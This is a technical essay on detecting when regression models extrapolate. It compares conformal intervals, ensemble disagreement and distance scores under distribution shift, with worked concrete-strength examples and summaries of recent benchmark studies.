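At $x = 3$ the model predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9. The error of 6.17 is 52 times the conformal half-width. The input lies 8.7 standard deviations from the mean, which is a clear warning. The spread is 0.081, which is eleven times its value at the centre but only about 1/76 of the error.

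Whether this spread counts as a warning depends on what the user compares it with. It never exceeds 0.018 within the training range, so a threshold based on that range would raise an alarm. An engineer who compared it with the error bar of 0.119 would ignore it until about $x = 4.2$, where the error is 13. With 10,000 training points of the same kind, the spread at $x = 3$ would fall to 0.008, but the error would still be 6.17.

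Now suppose the truth is $x^2$ up to 1, then drops slightly and follows the fitted line. The prediction at $x = 3$ is then exactly right. The distance and the spread are the same as before, so both alarms are false, and the conformal interval that was far too narrow now contains the truth. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the training data, because the two truths agree from 0 to 1. In the terms of Shen and Meinshausen, any class of functions that contains both truths has a gap of at least 6.17 at $x = 3$. The class of straight lines has a gap of zero there, but it contains neither truth.

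The relation between input and outcome can also change within the range of the training data. If every outcome rises by 1 after training, the true value at $x = 0.5$ becomes 1.25 while the model still predicts 0.33. The error is 0.92, even though the distance from the mean is zero and the spread is at its minimum.

With a second input, the distance can be large while the spread stays small. Let $z$ also range from 0 to 1 in training, independently of $x$ and with no effect on the outcome, so that no member of the ensemble uses it. Above 1, $z$ may start to matter, as temperature does for fresh concrete below freezing. If it adds $z - 1$ to the outcome, the error at $x = 0.5$ and $z = 2$ is again 0.92. The input is 5.2 standard deviations from the mean, but the members agree as closely as they do anywhere.

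The table collects these cases. An alarm means that a signal exceeds the largest value it takes in the training range.

| Situation | Error | Conformal half-width | Distance from the mean | Ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.5$, nothing has changed | 0.08 | 0.119, no alarm | 0, no alarm | 0.007, no alarm |
| $x = 3$, truth stays $x^2$ | 6.17 | 0.119, no alarm | 8.7, alarm | 0.081, alarm |
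| $x = 3$, truth follows the line beyond 1 | 0 | 0.119, no alarm | 8.7, alarm | 0.081, alarm |
| $x = 0.5$, $z = 2$, and $z$ matters above 1 | 0.92 | 0.119, no alarm | 5.2, alarm | 0.007, no alarm |
| $x = 0.5$, $z = 2$, and $z$ never matters | 0.08 | 0.119, no alarm | 5.2, alarm | 0.007, no alarm |
| $x = 0.5$, all outcomes have risen by 1 | 0.92 | 0.119, no alarm | 0, no alarm | 0.007, no alarm |

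Given a batch of inputs near $x = 3$ and correct weights, weighted conformal prediction would return infinite intervals in both $x = 3$ rows, so it would raise the same false alarm.

A more flexible model would fit the parabola better inside the data but would have the same problem outside it. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. A ReLU network continues at roughly its last slope, so at $x = 6$ it predicts about 27, while the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, which saturate, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. By contrast, a ReLU network trained on $|x|$, over an interval that includes the corner at zero, extrapolates with almost no error at any distance, so a distance score would raise a false alarm at every input far outside the interval.

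### Far from the data, but settled by a rule

A point's distance from the training data is also a separate matter from whether those data determine the answer there. Rocha and colleagues show this with the function $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, whose ripples get closer together away from the origin. They trained on 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and asked for predictions between 2.2 and 4 units.

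The function depends only on $u = x^2 + y^2$ and repeats whenever $u$ grows by $2\pi$. The training data cover values of $u$ from 1 to 4.84. At 3 units from the origin, $u$ is 9, and $9 - 2\pi \approx 2.72$ is inside that range, so the data and the repetition together determine the function's value there. At 2.5 units, $u$ is 6.25, which is not a whole number of periods from any value in the range, so they do not determine the function's value, even though this point is nearer to the training data.

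For the distant queries, $u$ runs from 4.84 to 16. The intervals from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16 repeat parts of the training range and make up 56.2% of the total length. In Rocha and colleagues' sample, 56.3% of the distant queries fell in these intervals.

Distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement both did worse than chance at identifying which of these queries the data leave open. A randomly chosen settled query was farther from the training data than a randomly chosen open one with probability 0.69, and it produced more disagreement with probability 0.67.

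Rocha and colleagues call a distance alarm on a settled query a false abstention. This is true for a model that uses the repetition, but the networks did not use it. The ensemble of six had an error of 4.43 on the settled queries and 4.21 on the open ones, for a function that stays between −1 and 1, so anyone relying on those networks needed a warning on both kinds of query. The result is strong evidence that distance does not measure what the data determine, but much weaker evidence that distance is a poor predictor of whether a given network is wrong.

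Rocha and colleagues discovered the function's repetition by searching through formulas. The search recovered the exact expression from the training points when the sine was among the permitted operations, but without it the best formula left a visible error on the training data. Someone who trusts the complete formula can also answer the open queries, so the 56.3% applies to someone who trusts only that the function repeats.

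The ensemble was overconfident throughout, with disagreement at less than a quarter of its error. It did worse on the function $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin. At unseen distances its error was 2.42, and its disagreement was 0.09 times that. A second ensemble received $r$ as its input, so direction could not affect its predictions. At unseen angles its error was 0.046 and its disagreement was 1.85 times as large, so the disagreement overstated the error. At unseen distances its error was 4.88, and its disagreement was no longer a reliable guide. A user who checked this ensemble's disagreement only at new angles would therefore have trusted it too much at new distances.

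### The argument for combining the signals

The argument for combining the signals into one validity indicator has three premises: the signals miss different failures, adding another signal increases detections more than false alarms, and the remaining failures are tolerable.

The table gives some support to the idea that the signals miss different failures, since the distance caught the change in $z$ and the spread did not. In related evidence from chemistry, *ElemeNet* (2026) reports that distance in a network's internal space can identify unusual molecules but has no formal relation to the size of the error, which the spread of an ensemble tracked better. A user might reasonably want both the distance and the spread.

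But signals can also fail together, even when the relation between input and outcome has not changed. Suppose the training inputs for the parabola cover only the intervals from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1. The fitted line predicts 0.453 at $x = 0.5$, where the true value is 0.25. The error of 0.203 is about five times the new conformal half-width of 0.040. The distance from the mean is again zero, and the bootstrap spread is again at its lowest. Adding these two signals would therefore not reveal the problem, but using the distance to the nearest training input, which is 0.4, would.

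Li and colleagues give a structural reason why feature-based and output-based scores can fail on the same inputs in classifiers. A network computes its outputs from the features in its last hidden layer, so a novel input with the same features as a familiar one also has the same outputs, and neither score detects it. They conclude that combining the two scores does not fix this. For the concrete network that keeps only the ratio of water to cement, only a distance between the raw inputs can distinguish a lean mix from a rich one with the same ratio. The source of the signals' information therefore matters more than the number of signals.

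A further signal should add detections faster than it adds false alarms. If an indicator raises an alarm whenever either of two signals does, and each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate is between 5% and 10%. The gain in detections depends on how much the signals' misses overlap, which a user can't measure without examples of failure. Requiring both signals to agree lowers the false-alarm rate, but it can't add detections and may lose some. It would not help at $x = 3$, where the distance and the spread raise the same alarm whether the error is 6.17 or zero.

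False alarms of this kind are hard to avoid because the size of a shift does not determine the harm it does. If the inputs to the fitted line all move between 0.95 and 1, every 90% interval misses. If they all move between 0.75 and 0.80, no error exceeds about 0.02, although the total variation distance is 0.95 in both cases. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a classifier's loss of accuracy depends only on how much a shift changes the weight of the cases that the model gets wrong.

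They also measured what a second signal adds when detecting harmful shifts in whole batches of cases. Their model was TabPFN, a network pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables. For the first signal, they briefly retrained the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying accurate on ordinary labelled cases, which is easier when the batch is unfamiliar. The second signal was a drop in the network's confidence. Across 15 datasets, the retraining signal alone detected 80% of harmful shifts and raised an alarm on 50% of harmless ones. Requiring both signals lowered detection only slightly, to 77%, and cut false alarms to 17%.

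The value of adding a second signal depends on which one the user already has. The drop in confidence, used alone, detected 97% of harmful shifts and raised an alarm on 24% of harmless ones. The published rates imply that raising an alarm when either signal fired would have detected 99% of harmful shifts and flagged 57% of harmless ones. Adding the drop in confidence to the retraining signal in this way would have raised detection by 20 percentage points and false alarms by 7, whereas adding the retraining signal to the drop in confidence would have raised detection by less than 3 points and false alarms by 33. But confidence is not a safe choice in general, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that an overconfident network would suppress true alarms.

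### What no combination can detect

The last row of the table is beyond the reach of all three signals, and of anything built from them. Let $D$ be the source data and $g(x, D)$ any indicator computed from the new input and the source data, including every fusion of such indicators. If the relation between input and outcome changes and the inputs do not, then for every threshold $\tau$

$$P\big(g(X, D) > \tau \;\text{after the change}\big) = P\big(g(X, D) > \tau \;\text{before the change}\big),$$

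because neither $X$ nor $D$ has changed its distribution. The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5.

The fitted model adds no information to $g$, because it is a function of the source data. Pooling many inputs does not help either if their joint distribution stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument for monitoring systems that work without outcomes.

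*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) pooled uncertainty scores over 10,000 photographs. The pooled score detected corrupted photographs with an AUROC of 0.955. When the photographs stayed the same and only their correct labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, as the proof requires. Nguyen and colleagues also note that a monitor without labels cannot detect such a change, however much harm it does.

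Relabelled pictures are an artificial case, and a defender of fusion could reply that the relation between inputs and outcome seldom changes while the inputs stay exactly the same. This is the best argument that the remaining misses are tolerable, and it has some merit. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that affect both the inputs and the outcome. When such a factor shifts, the inputs and the relation can change together. If a concrete plant changes cement supplier, for instance, its engineers may adjust the mixes, and the same mix may also reach a different strength. The new mixes could then set off an alarm that the change in strength alone would not.

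The same point also counts against the defence. The alarm responds to the change in the mixes, not the change in strength, so a supplier whose cement is much weaker would pass almost unnoticed if the mixes were adjusted only a little. Such changes do not seem to be rare. Reddy and colleagues report that hidden confounding is prevalent in real benchmark tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise describes changes in the relation as prevalent in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders, whereas in image recognition the right label for a picture tends to stay the same. Regression models in engineering often work from a short table of measured inputs, and the claim that the remaining misses are tolerable is weakest for models of this kind.

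When the signals contradict one another, observed outcomes can settle the disagreement. Sanderink followed a model that ranks US shares by expected return. Its rankings stopped working in 2021 and again in 2024, without a warning rise in market volatility. Over the long test period, pooled uncertainty scores identified the model's bad days with an AUROC of about 0.55. A monitor that compared the rankings with early, partial returns reached 0.796. The monitor is useful only if returns arrive before the damage is done, and early outcomes are easier to get for shares than for concrete.

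Even a monitor that uses outcomes has blind spots, which depend on the score it tracks. Conformal tests of exchangeability check whether the scores of new cases still rank evenly among the old ones. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that no such test can detect a shift that preserves the distribution of the score it uses. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) gives an example with two normally distributed variables in which a large shift leaves the ranks perfectly even.

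Some changes that a test on the conformal scores misses are harmless. If the score is the absolute error and its distribution stays the same, the conformal intervals keep their coverage. But suppose a model's errors used to be +0.1 and −0.1 equally often and are now always +0.1. A test on the absolute errors detects nothing because they haven't changed, yet the average of a hundred predictions, which used to be nearly exact, is now off by 0.1. A test on the signed errors would detect the change within a few dozen cases.

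## How a detector of extrapolation is scored

Whether one warning signal works better than another depends on which alarms count as correct. Researchers use three kinds of label to decide this. With a membership label, an alarm is correct if the input came from a different dataset or group than the training data. With an error label, it is correct if the prediction was off by more than a set amount. With an uncertainty label, it is correct if the model's error bar was wrong.

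### One detector, three labels

The following invented example has six concrete specimens. Plant A supplied the training data and plant B did not. The detector measures each specimen's distance from the training inputs.

| Specimen | Distance | From plant B? | Error (MPa) | Error above 10? | Stated error bar (MPa) | Error outside the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | No | 2 | No | ±5 | No |
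| 2 | 0.6 | No | 14 | Yes | ±16 | No |
| 3 | 0.9 | No | 3 | No | ±5 | No |
| 4 | 2.1 | Yes | 4 | No | ±3 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.8 | Yes | 12 | Yes | ±15 | No |
| 6 | 3.5 | Yes | 5 | No | ±4 | Yes |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | | 0.50 | | 0.88 |

The distance separates the plants perfectly but ranks large errors no better than chance.

Real detectors can also be much better at recognising new kinds of input than at catching errors on familiar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that, for image classifiers, a nearest-neighbour distance separated new kinds of pictures from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.88, but separated misclassified familiar pictures from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. The network's own confidence reached 0.85 on the second task.

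A perfect membership detector can still miss some of a model's errors and reject some of its correct predictions. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated such a detector for image classifiers by using the true labels as its output. When the unusual pictures showed objects outside the known classes, the detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median test, because the classifier also misclassified familiar pictures. When the pictures were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, the detector also rejected many correct predictions. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge such detectors by the errors they catch.

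For regression, that requires a definition of an error. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, set a tolerance $\epsilon$ and prove that the best possible detector raises an alarm when

$$P\big(|Y - f(x)| > \epsilon \;\big|\; X = x\big) > \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how sensitive it is. If this probability is the same at every input, no detector can do better than chance.

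Noise also limits the AUROC when the probability of a large error varies between inputs. Suppose half of the inputs have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the other half have a standard deviation of 3, and an error above 2 counts as large. A detector that always identifies the correct half has an AUROC of only 0.79, because some high-risk predictions have small errors and some low-risk ones have large errors. An AUROC of 0.75 would be close to the best possible here, but a reader could not tell without knowing the noise.

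I think the error label is still the right one for a validity indicator, preferably applied to groups of cases so that the noise averages out. The membership label can be assigned without knowing outcomes, but scoring against it can reward useless alarms. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) built 264 tests for models of material properties by holding out chemical families and crystal types. In 111 of them, the average error on the held-out group was no larger than on ordinary materials.

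### A density score tested against four labels

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, tested a single detector against four labels. They rescale the features and estimate the density $\hat p$ of the training inputs with a kernel that falls to exactly zero beyond a fixed distance. The dissimilarity of a new input is

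$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{\hat p(x)}{\max_i \hat p(x_i)},$$

where $i$ runs over the training inputs. It is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 wherever the estimated density is zero. An input is "in domain" if $d$ is below a threshold.

To check these decisions, they used four definitions of what is truly in domain:

- Chemistry: the material belongs to a group that experts consider similar to the training materials.
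- Single error: the absolute error is smaller than the mean absolute deviation of the training outcomes, which is roughly the error of a model that always predicts the mean.
- Group error: among cases with similar $d$, the root-mean-square error is smaller than the standard deviation of the training outcomes.
- Group uncertainty: among cases with similar $d$, the stated uncertainties fit the actual errors better than those of a naive model that always gives the mean and standard deviation of the outcomes.

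The last label is based on a comparison between the cumulative distribution of the errors, each divided by its stated uncertainty, and that of a standard normal distribution. The area between the two curves measures the mismatch.

The five datasets covered diffusion of impurities through metals (408 cases), embrittlement of reactor steels (2,049), strength of steels (312), critical temperatures of superconductors (6,252), and a synthetic function of five inputs. The models trained on each dataset were a random forest and ensembles of neural networks, support vector regressors and linear regressions.

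For the three labels that use outcomes, familiar test cases came from ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Unfamiliar ones came from grouping the data into two or three clusters, training on all but one and testing on the one left out. This gives few tests, so the cases within each cluster were also resampled and the procedure repeated.

They then pooled the test cases and chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With in-domain cases as the positives, precision is the share of accepted cases that are truly in domain, and recall is the share of in-domain cases that the detector accepts.

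| Label | Runs | Range of F1 | Runs with F1 of 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 6 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 1 |
| Single error | 20 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0 |
| Group error | 20 | 0.76 to 1.00 | 16 |
| Group uncertainty | 20 | 0 to 1.00 | 9 |

For steel strength, scores differed greatly between labels. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.99 for chemistry but between 0.62 and 0.83 for single errors, depending on the model. Accepting everything would have given 0.50 for chemistry and between 0.45 and 0.64 for single errors. The label explains only part of the gap, because the test cases also differed. The outsiders in the chemistry test were fifteen alloys, ten of them based on copper or aluminium. The error test was harder because it compared the 312 steels with one another.

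For the synthetic function, only the allowed error changes while the predictions and scores stay the same, so the results isolate the effect of the label. With the random forest and the usual cutoff, precision was 0.93 and recall was 0.86. When the allowed error was cut to a quarter of its original value, precision rose to 0.97 and recall fell to 0.73. When it was cut to a hundredth of its original value, almost every prediction counted as bad and precision fell to 0.19.

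Schultz and colleagues consider an F1 above 0.7 good, and 18 of the 20 single-error runs reached it. But if a share $b$ of the cases is in domain, accepting every case gives an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$, which is above 0.7 whenever $b$ is above 0.54. In seven of the 20 runs, recall was 1.00 and precision equalled the share of in-domain cases, so the chosen threshold accepted all or nearly all cases. Six of these seven runs still had an F1 above 0.7. The ranking by $d$ was informative in all 20 runs, since the area under the precision-recall curve always exceeded the baseline, but the F1 scores overstate how useful the detector was with its chosen threshold.

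The near-perfect results for group errors come from runs with only a few groups each, formed by sorting the cases by $d$. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold on the same groups can overfit. The results are good evidence that average error rises with dissimilarity, but not that $d$ can pick out individual bad predictions.

The method could not learn a useful threshold when the data had no distinct clusters to leave out. On the diffusion data, F1 was about 0.09 lower with larger feature sets than with 25 or 50 features. Materials researchers already use the method to decide which candidates to follow up. In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026), candidates outside the domain get low priority for computationally demanding calculations.

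### Creating shifted test data

Leaving out clusters is popular because it works on any table of inputs. However, Schultz and colleagues formed their clusters from the same features that their density score uses, so the held-out cases were unusual in the way the score measures. The results also depend on the clustering. In *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*, Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022) warn that clusters can differ greatly in size, and recommend a version of the method that applies a kernel to the data.

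A held-out cluster may not be difficult to predict. In one of Yu and colleagues' checks, the average error for refractive index was 0.408 on held-out clusters and 0.429 on ordinary test cases. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) makes a hard test more likely by holding out the cluster farthest from the overall mean. It also holds out whole chemical categories, which are easier to interpret, but this meant discarding 451 of the 1,705 materials because they fitted several categories or none.

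Splitting the data by date better matches how people use a model. *SIMPD* (Landrum, Beckers and colleagues, 2023) calls it the gold standard in medicinal chemistry. Chemists tend to make families of similar compounds, and a random split puts members of the same family in both the training and the test data. *Beyond the hype* compared models that predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target. The average correlation between predicted and true classes was 0.49 with a random split, but only 0.18 when the models were trained on data published before 2013 and tested on later data.

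The drawback of testing on later data is that many things change at once. If a detector misses the model's errors, the inputs may have changed in a way it did not detect, or the relation between input and outcome may have changed, and the test alone does not show which. Many datasets also have no dates.

Splitting the data along a physical variable, such as concrete age at 28 days, avoids this ambiguity because the engineer knows which variable moved and how far. The engineer can also move the split to make the test harder. But a simple range check on that variable then separates the two sides with an AUROC of 1, or very nearly, so a high AUROC from a more sophisticated detector means little unless the label is the model's error rather than the side of the split a point falls on.

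The training and test data can also be split by outcome. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) holds out materials whose formation energy lies beyond the training range, although they belong to familiar structural groups. This split imitates a search for record-breaking materials, and it is a hard test for an out-of-distribution score because the inputs may resemble the training data.

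To estimate how well a detector will perform in use, I would split the data by date if dates exist. Splitting along single variables is better for finding where the detector fails, and holding out clusters is a reasonable fallback when neither split is possible.

### The error that remains after refusals

A risk-coverage curve shows the average error on accepted cases as the user refuses more of the cases with the highest scores. "Coverage" here means the share of cases accepted, which has nothing to do with the coverage of prediction intervals, so this section calls it the acceptance rate. For a score $s$, a threshold $\tau$ and a loss $\ell$ such as the absolute error, *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the risk in a form equivalent to

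$$R(\tau) = \frac{E\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(X)\le\tau\}\big]}{P\big(s(X)\le\tau\big)}.$$

The numerator adds up the losses on accepted cases only, and the denominator is the acceptance rate.

For the six concrete specimens, the curve is as follows.

| Specimens accepted | Mean error, refusing by distance (MPa) | Mean error, refusing the worst first (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
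| 4 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Refusing specimens at random would leave the expected error at 6.7, however many were refused. Refusing them by distance hardly improves on that until only one specimen is left, even though distance tells the plants apart with an AUROC of 1.

A common summary is the area under the curve, which for these six points is their average. It is 6.0 for the distance, 6.7 for random refusal and 3.8 for the perfect order, so the distance closes 25% of the gap between random and perfect. All of this gain comes from the last row. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this area for giving too much weight to the most trusted cases, and proposes dividing the total loss on accepted cases by the number of all cases instead of the number accepted. With that change, the distance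 closes only 11% of the gap.

The curve is more informative than AUROC when the size of an error matters, since misses of 11 MPa and 50 MPa get the same error label. It also shows how many predictions the user must discard to reach a given accuracy. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) adds that AUROC can mislead when the detectors belong to different prediction models. A poor model with many obvious errors can have a higher AUROC than a good model with a few subtle ones, even if the poor model's accepted predictions are worse.

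Yu and colleagues found that a detector's scores can somewhat predict how large the error will be even when they barely indicate which group a material came from. The best of their fifteen detectors had an average membership AUROC of only 0.53. Yet for the eight detectors they checked, refusing the cases with the highest scores closed, on average, between 14% and 37% of the gap between random and perfect refusal.

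The height of the curve depends on the mix of cases in the test. Yu and colleagues used equal numbers of ordinary and held-out materials, so a user who meets few unusual materials would get a different curve. AUROC with a membership label does not depend on this mix.

### When few queries extrapolate

Suppose 2% of the queries to a surrogate model extrapolate, and an alarm catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 queries:

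| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Ordinary | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, or about one in four. In general, with a share $\pi$ of extrapolating queries, a detection rate $t$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With the same detection rate and false-alarm rate, an alarm would be right 94% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds.

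A detector with one correct flag in four is still worth using if a missed extrapolation costs more than four checks, because the engineer has to check about four flagged designs to find each extrapolating one. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

*Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) recommends precision-recall curves over ROC curves when one class is much rarer than the other. This helps only if the rare class counts as positive. The alarm in the example has an F1 of 0.38 when extrapolating queries are the positives. When ordinary queries are the positives, as in Schultz and colleagues' work, its F1 is 0.97, which is lower than the 0.99 for having no alarm at all.

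### Why the threshold must not come from the target data

If the true false-alarm rate in this example were 10% instead of 5%, only one flag in seven would be correct. The false-alarm rate in use therefore has to match the reported rate. The rank rule described earlier needs only ordinary calibration cases, so an engineer can set the threshold before any target data arrive.

Choosing the threshold on the target test cases makes a detector look better than it is. For example, suppose a detector's score is random noise and the test set has 20 ordinary cases and 20 shifted ones. At the threshold that works best on those 40 cases, the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 17 percentage points on average, but on new cases the average difference is zero.

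More data would shrink this error, but the threshold would still suit only one shift. If the ordinary specimens are at most 28 days old and the shifted ones are all 90 days old, a threshold of 60 days separates the two groups perfectly but misses every 45-day specimen.

Schultz and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their held-out clusters come from data the modeller already has. But they report precision and recall on the same cases they used to choose the threshold. The outliers available while building a detector may also differ from those that appear later, so Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, use three datasets: one of ordinary cases, one of outliers for tuning the detector, and one of different outliers for testing it.

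## When each signal failed in tests on shifted data

A signal that works well on ordinary test cases can stop working once the data shift, and how soon depends on the size of the shift. Lawal and colleagues measured this for 12 ways of making 95% intervals, at three degrees of shift, on seven engineering datasets, including the concrete specimens and the air sensor. Other researchers have tested out-of-distribution scores and ensemble disagreement on images, catalysts and fluid flows, and their results partly conflict.

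### Coverage at three degrees of shift

For the baseline, Lawal and colleagues split the source data at random. For the soft shift, they chose one variable in each dataset, such as curing age or ship speed, and made its high values rare in the source. With $z$ for the distance of a case from the variable's mean, in standard deviations, the case entered the source data with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}}.$$

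This is 82% at one standard deviation below the mean, 50% at the mean and 18% at one standard deviation above it. The remaining cases formed the target, so source and target still overlapped.

Under the hard shift, all target cases in five of the datasets lay beyond the source range of the chosen variable. The other two datasets had familiar inputs but a changed relation between input and outcome. One was the air sensor in winter. The other was a simulation of aircraft engines, where the task is to predict how many flights an engine has left. The training engines had a failing compressor, and many of the target engines had a failing fan as well. (For the soft shift in this dataset, the source included a few engines from the target group.)

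The methods included a Gaussian process, a deep ensemble, dropout and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for every weight. NGBoost uses decision trees to predict a mean and a spread. Three quantile methods predict the two ends of the interval directly. The four conformal methods adjust a base model's intervals using held-out source data. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on source data alone, as an engineer would have to, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives the mean coverage over the seven datasets. The last column gives the mean interval width under hard shift, as a multiple of the range of all outcomes in the dataset.

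| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Quantile boosted trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
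| Quantile neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal (boosted trees) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression (boosted trees) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88, answered cases only | 0.36, answered cases only |

With a random split, all four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the test cases on every dataset. The soft shift reduced average coverage only a little, but Lawal and colleagues found larger failures when they divided the target cases into groups. The deep ensemble's coverage was 91% on average and 81% in the worst group, and split conformal prediction's was 89% and 79%. In three of the datasets, the groups were bands of the shifted variable, and coverage was worst in the bands farthest from the source. Only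 the conformal Gaussian process and the weighted method kept coverage in the worst group at 90% or above.

Under hard shift, mean coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. On the five datasets with inputs beyond the source range, coverage averaged 0.46 across these methods, and single results ranged from 0 to 1. Lawal and colleagues ranked the methods by the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus, for each miss, 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval. No method had the best score on more than two datasets, and a statistical test showed no consistent order among the methods. Seven datasets are too few to reveal small differences, so the methods may not be equally good, but an engineer could not have picked a safe one from this comparison.

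Conformal intervals had already failed in a similar way on images. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) trained networks to estimate a number from a small picture, such as the volume of a heart chamber from an ultrasound image or the area of a skin lesion from a photograph. They built 90% intervals in five ways, including quantile regression and ensembles, and applied a conformal correction to each using held-out data. On two synthetic datasets without shift, coverage was between 90% and 91%. On six real datasets, most of which came from different hospitals, countries or stages of the heartbeat than the training pictures, coverage ranged from 55% to 89%.

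These figures are higher than many of the engineering ones, even though the intended coverage was lower. This is probably because most of the image tests resembled the soft shift, with target pictures that overlapped with the training ones. On the synthetic data, Gustafsson and colleagues also increased the shift in steps, and coverage fell with each step.

In both studies, coverage generally fell most where the predictions worsened most. Lawal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the growth in typical error and the loss of coverage across 77 combinations of method and dataset. An engineer with a few outcomes from the new setting can therefore learn a good deal about the intervals by comparing the model's errors there with its errors on held-out source data.

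### Intervals that stayed put and intervals that grew too wide

Tree-based models failed most clearly, because their predictions and intervals stay constant beyond the training range. For buildings with 40% glazing, coverage was 0.02 for NGBoost and both kinds of quantile trees, 0.03 for split conformal prediction and 0.04 for conformalised quantile regression. On yacht hulls above the tested speeds, where drag rises steeply, none of the five methods covered any of the target cases.

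Tree-based intervals also gave little indication of which predictions were worst. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between width and error was about 0 for split conformal prediction, whose width is constant, and 0.22 to 0.23 for the quantile trees. Widening every interval by the same factor would improve coverage but would not help identify the worst predictions.

Gaussian processes reached the highest coverage under hard shift because their intervals widen away from the data, by an amount that depends on the kernel. On the ship's gas turbine, a Gaussian process with the most common kernel covered every target case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the range of all outcomes in the dataset, too wide to be useful to an engineer. Choosing kernels by validation on source data reduced coverage to 0.80 and interval width to 1.39 times the range. On the glazed buildings, the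 same method raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48.

Prediction intervals can have high coverage even when the predictions are worse than a constant. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested a mixture of three Gaussian processes on catalysts for the oxygen-producing half of water splitting. They trained it on 406 catalysts with low cobalt levels and applied it to 56 with higher levels. One version multiplied the predicted standard deviation by a factor between 1 and 4 that grew with three measures of distance from the training data, then by a constant fitted to errors on held-out low-cobalt catalysts. Its 90% intervals contained all 56 true values, but its predictions had an $R^2$ of −7.743.

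$R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the outcomes, so the mean squared error here was 8.7 times the variance. The typical error was about three times the standard deviation of the 56 outcomes, or three times the error from predicting their average every time. Every interval contained the true outcome, so each half-width was at least as large as the error, and a typical interval must have been at least about six standard deviations wide.

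These intervals were, however, 2.9 times as wide on average as those for held-out source cases. In a second test, on catalysts that oxidise formate, the same procedure widened the intervals by only 17%, and the predictions were much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.52. Comparing widths would have shown a user which model to distrust, but comparing coverage would not, because coverage was 100% for the bad predictions and 98% for the better ones.

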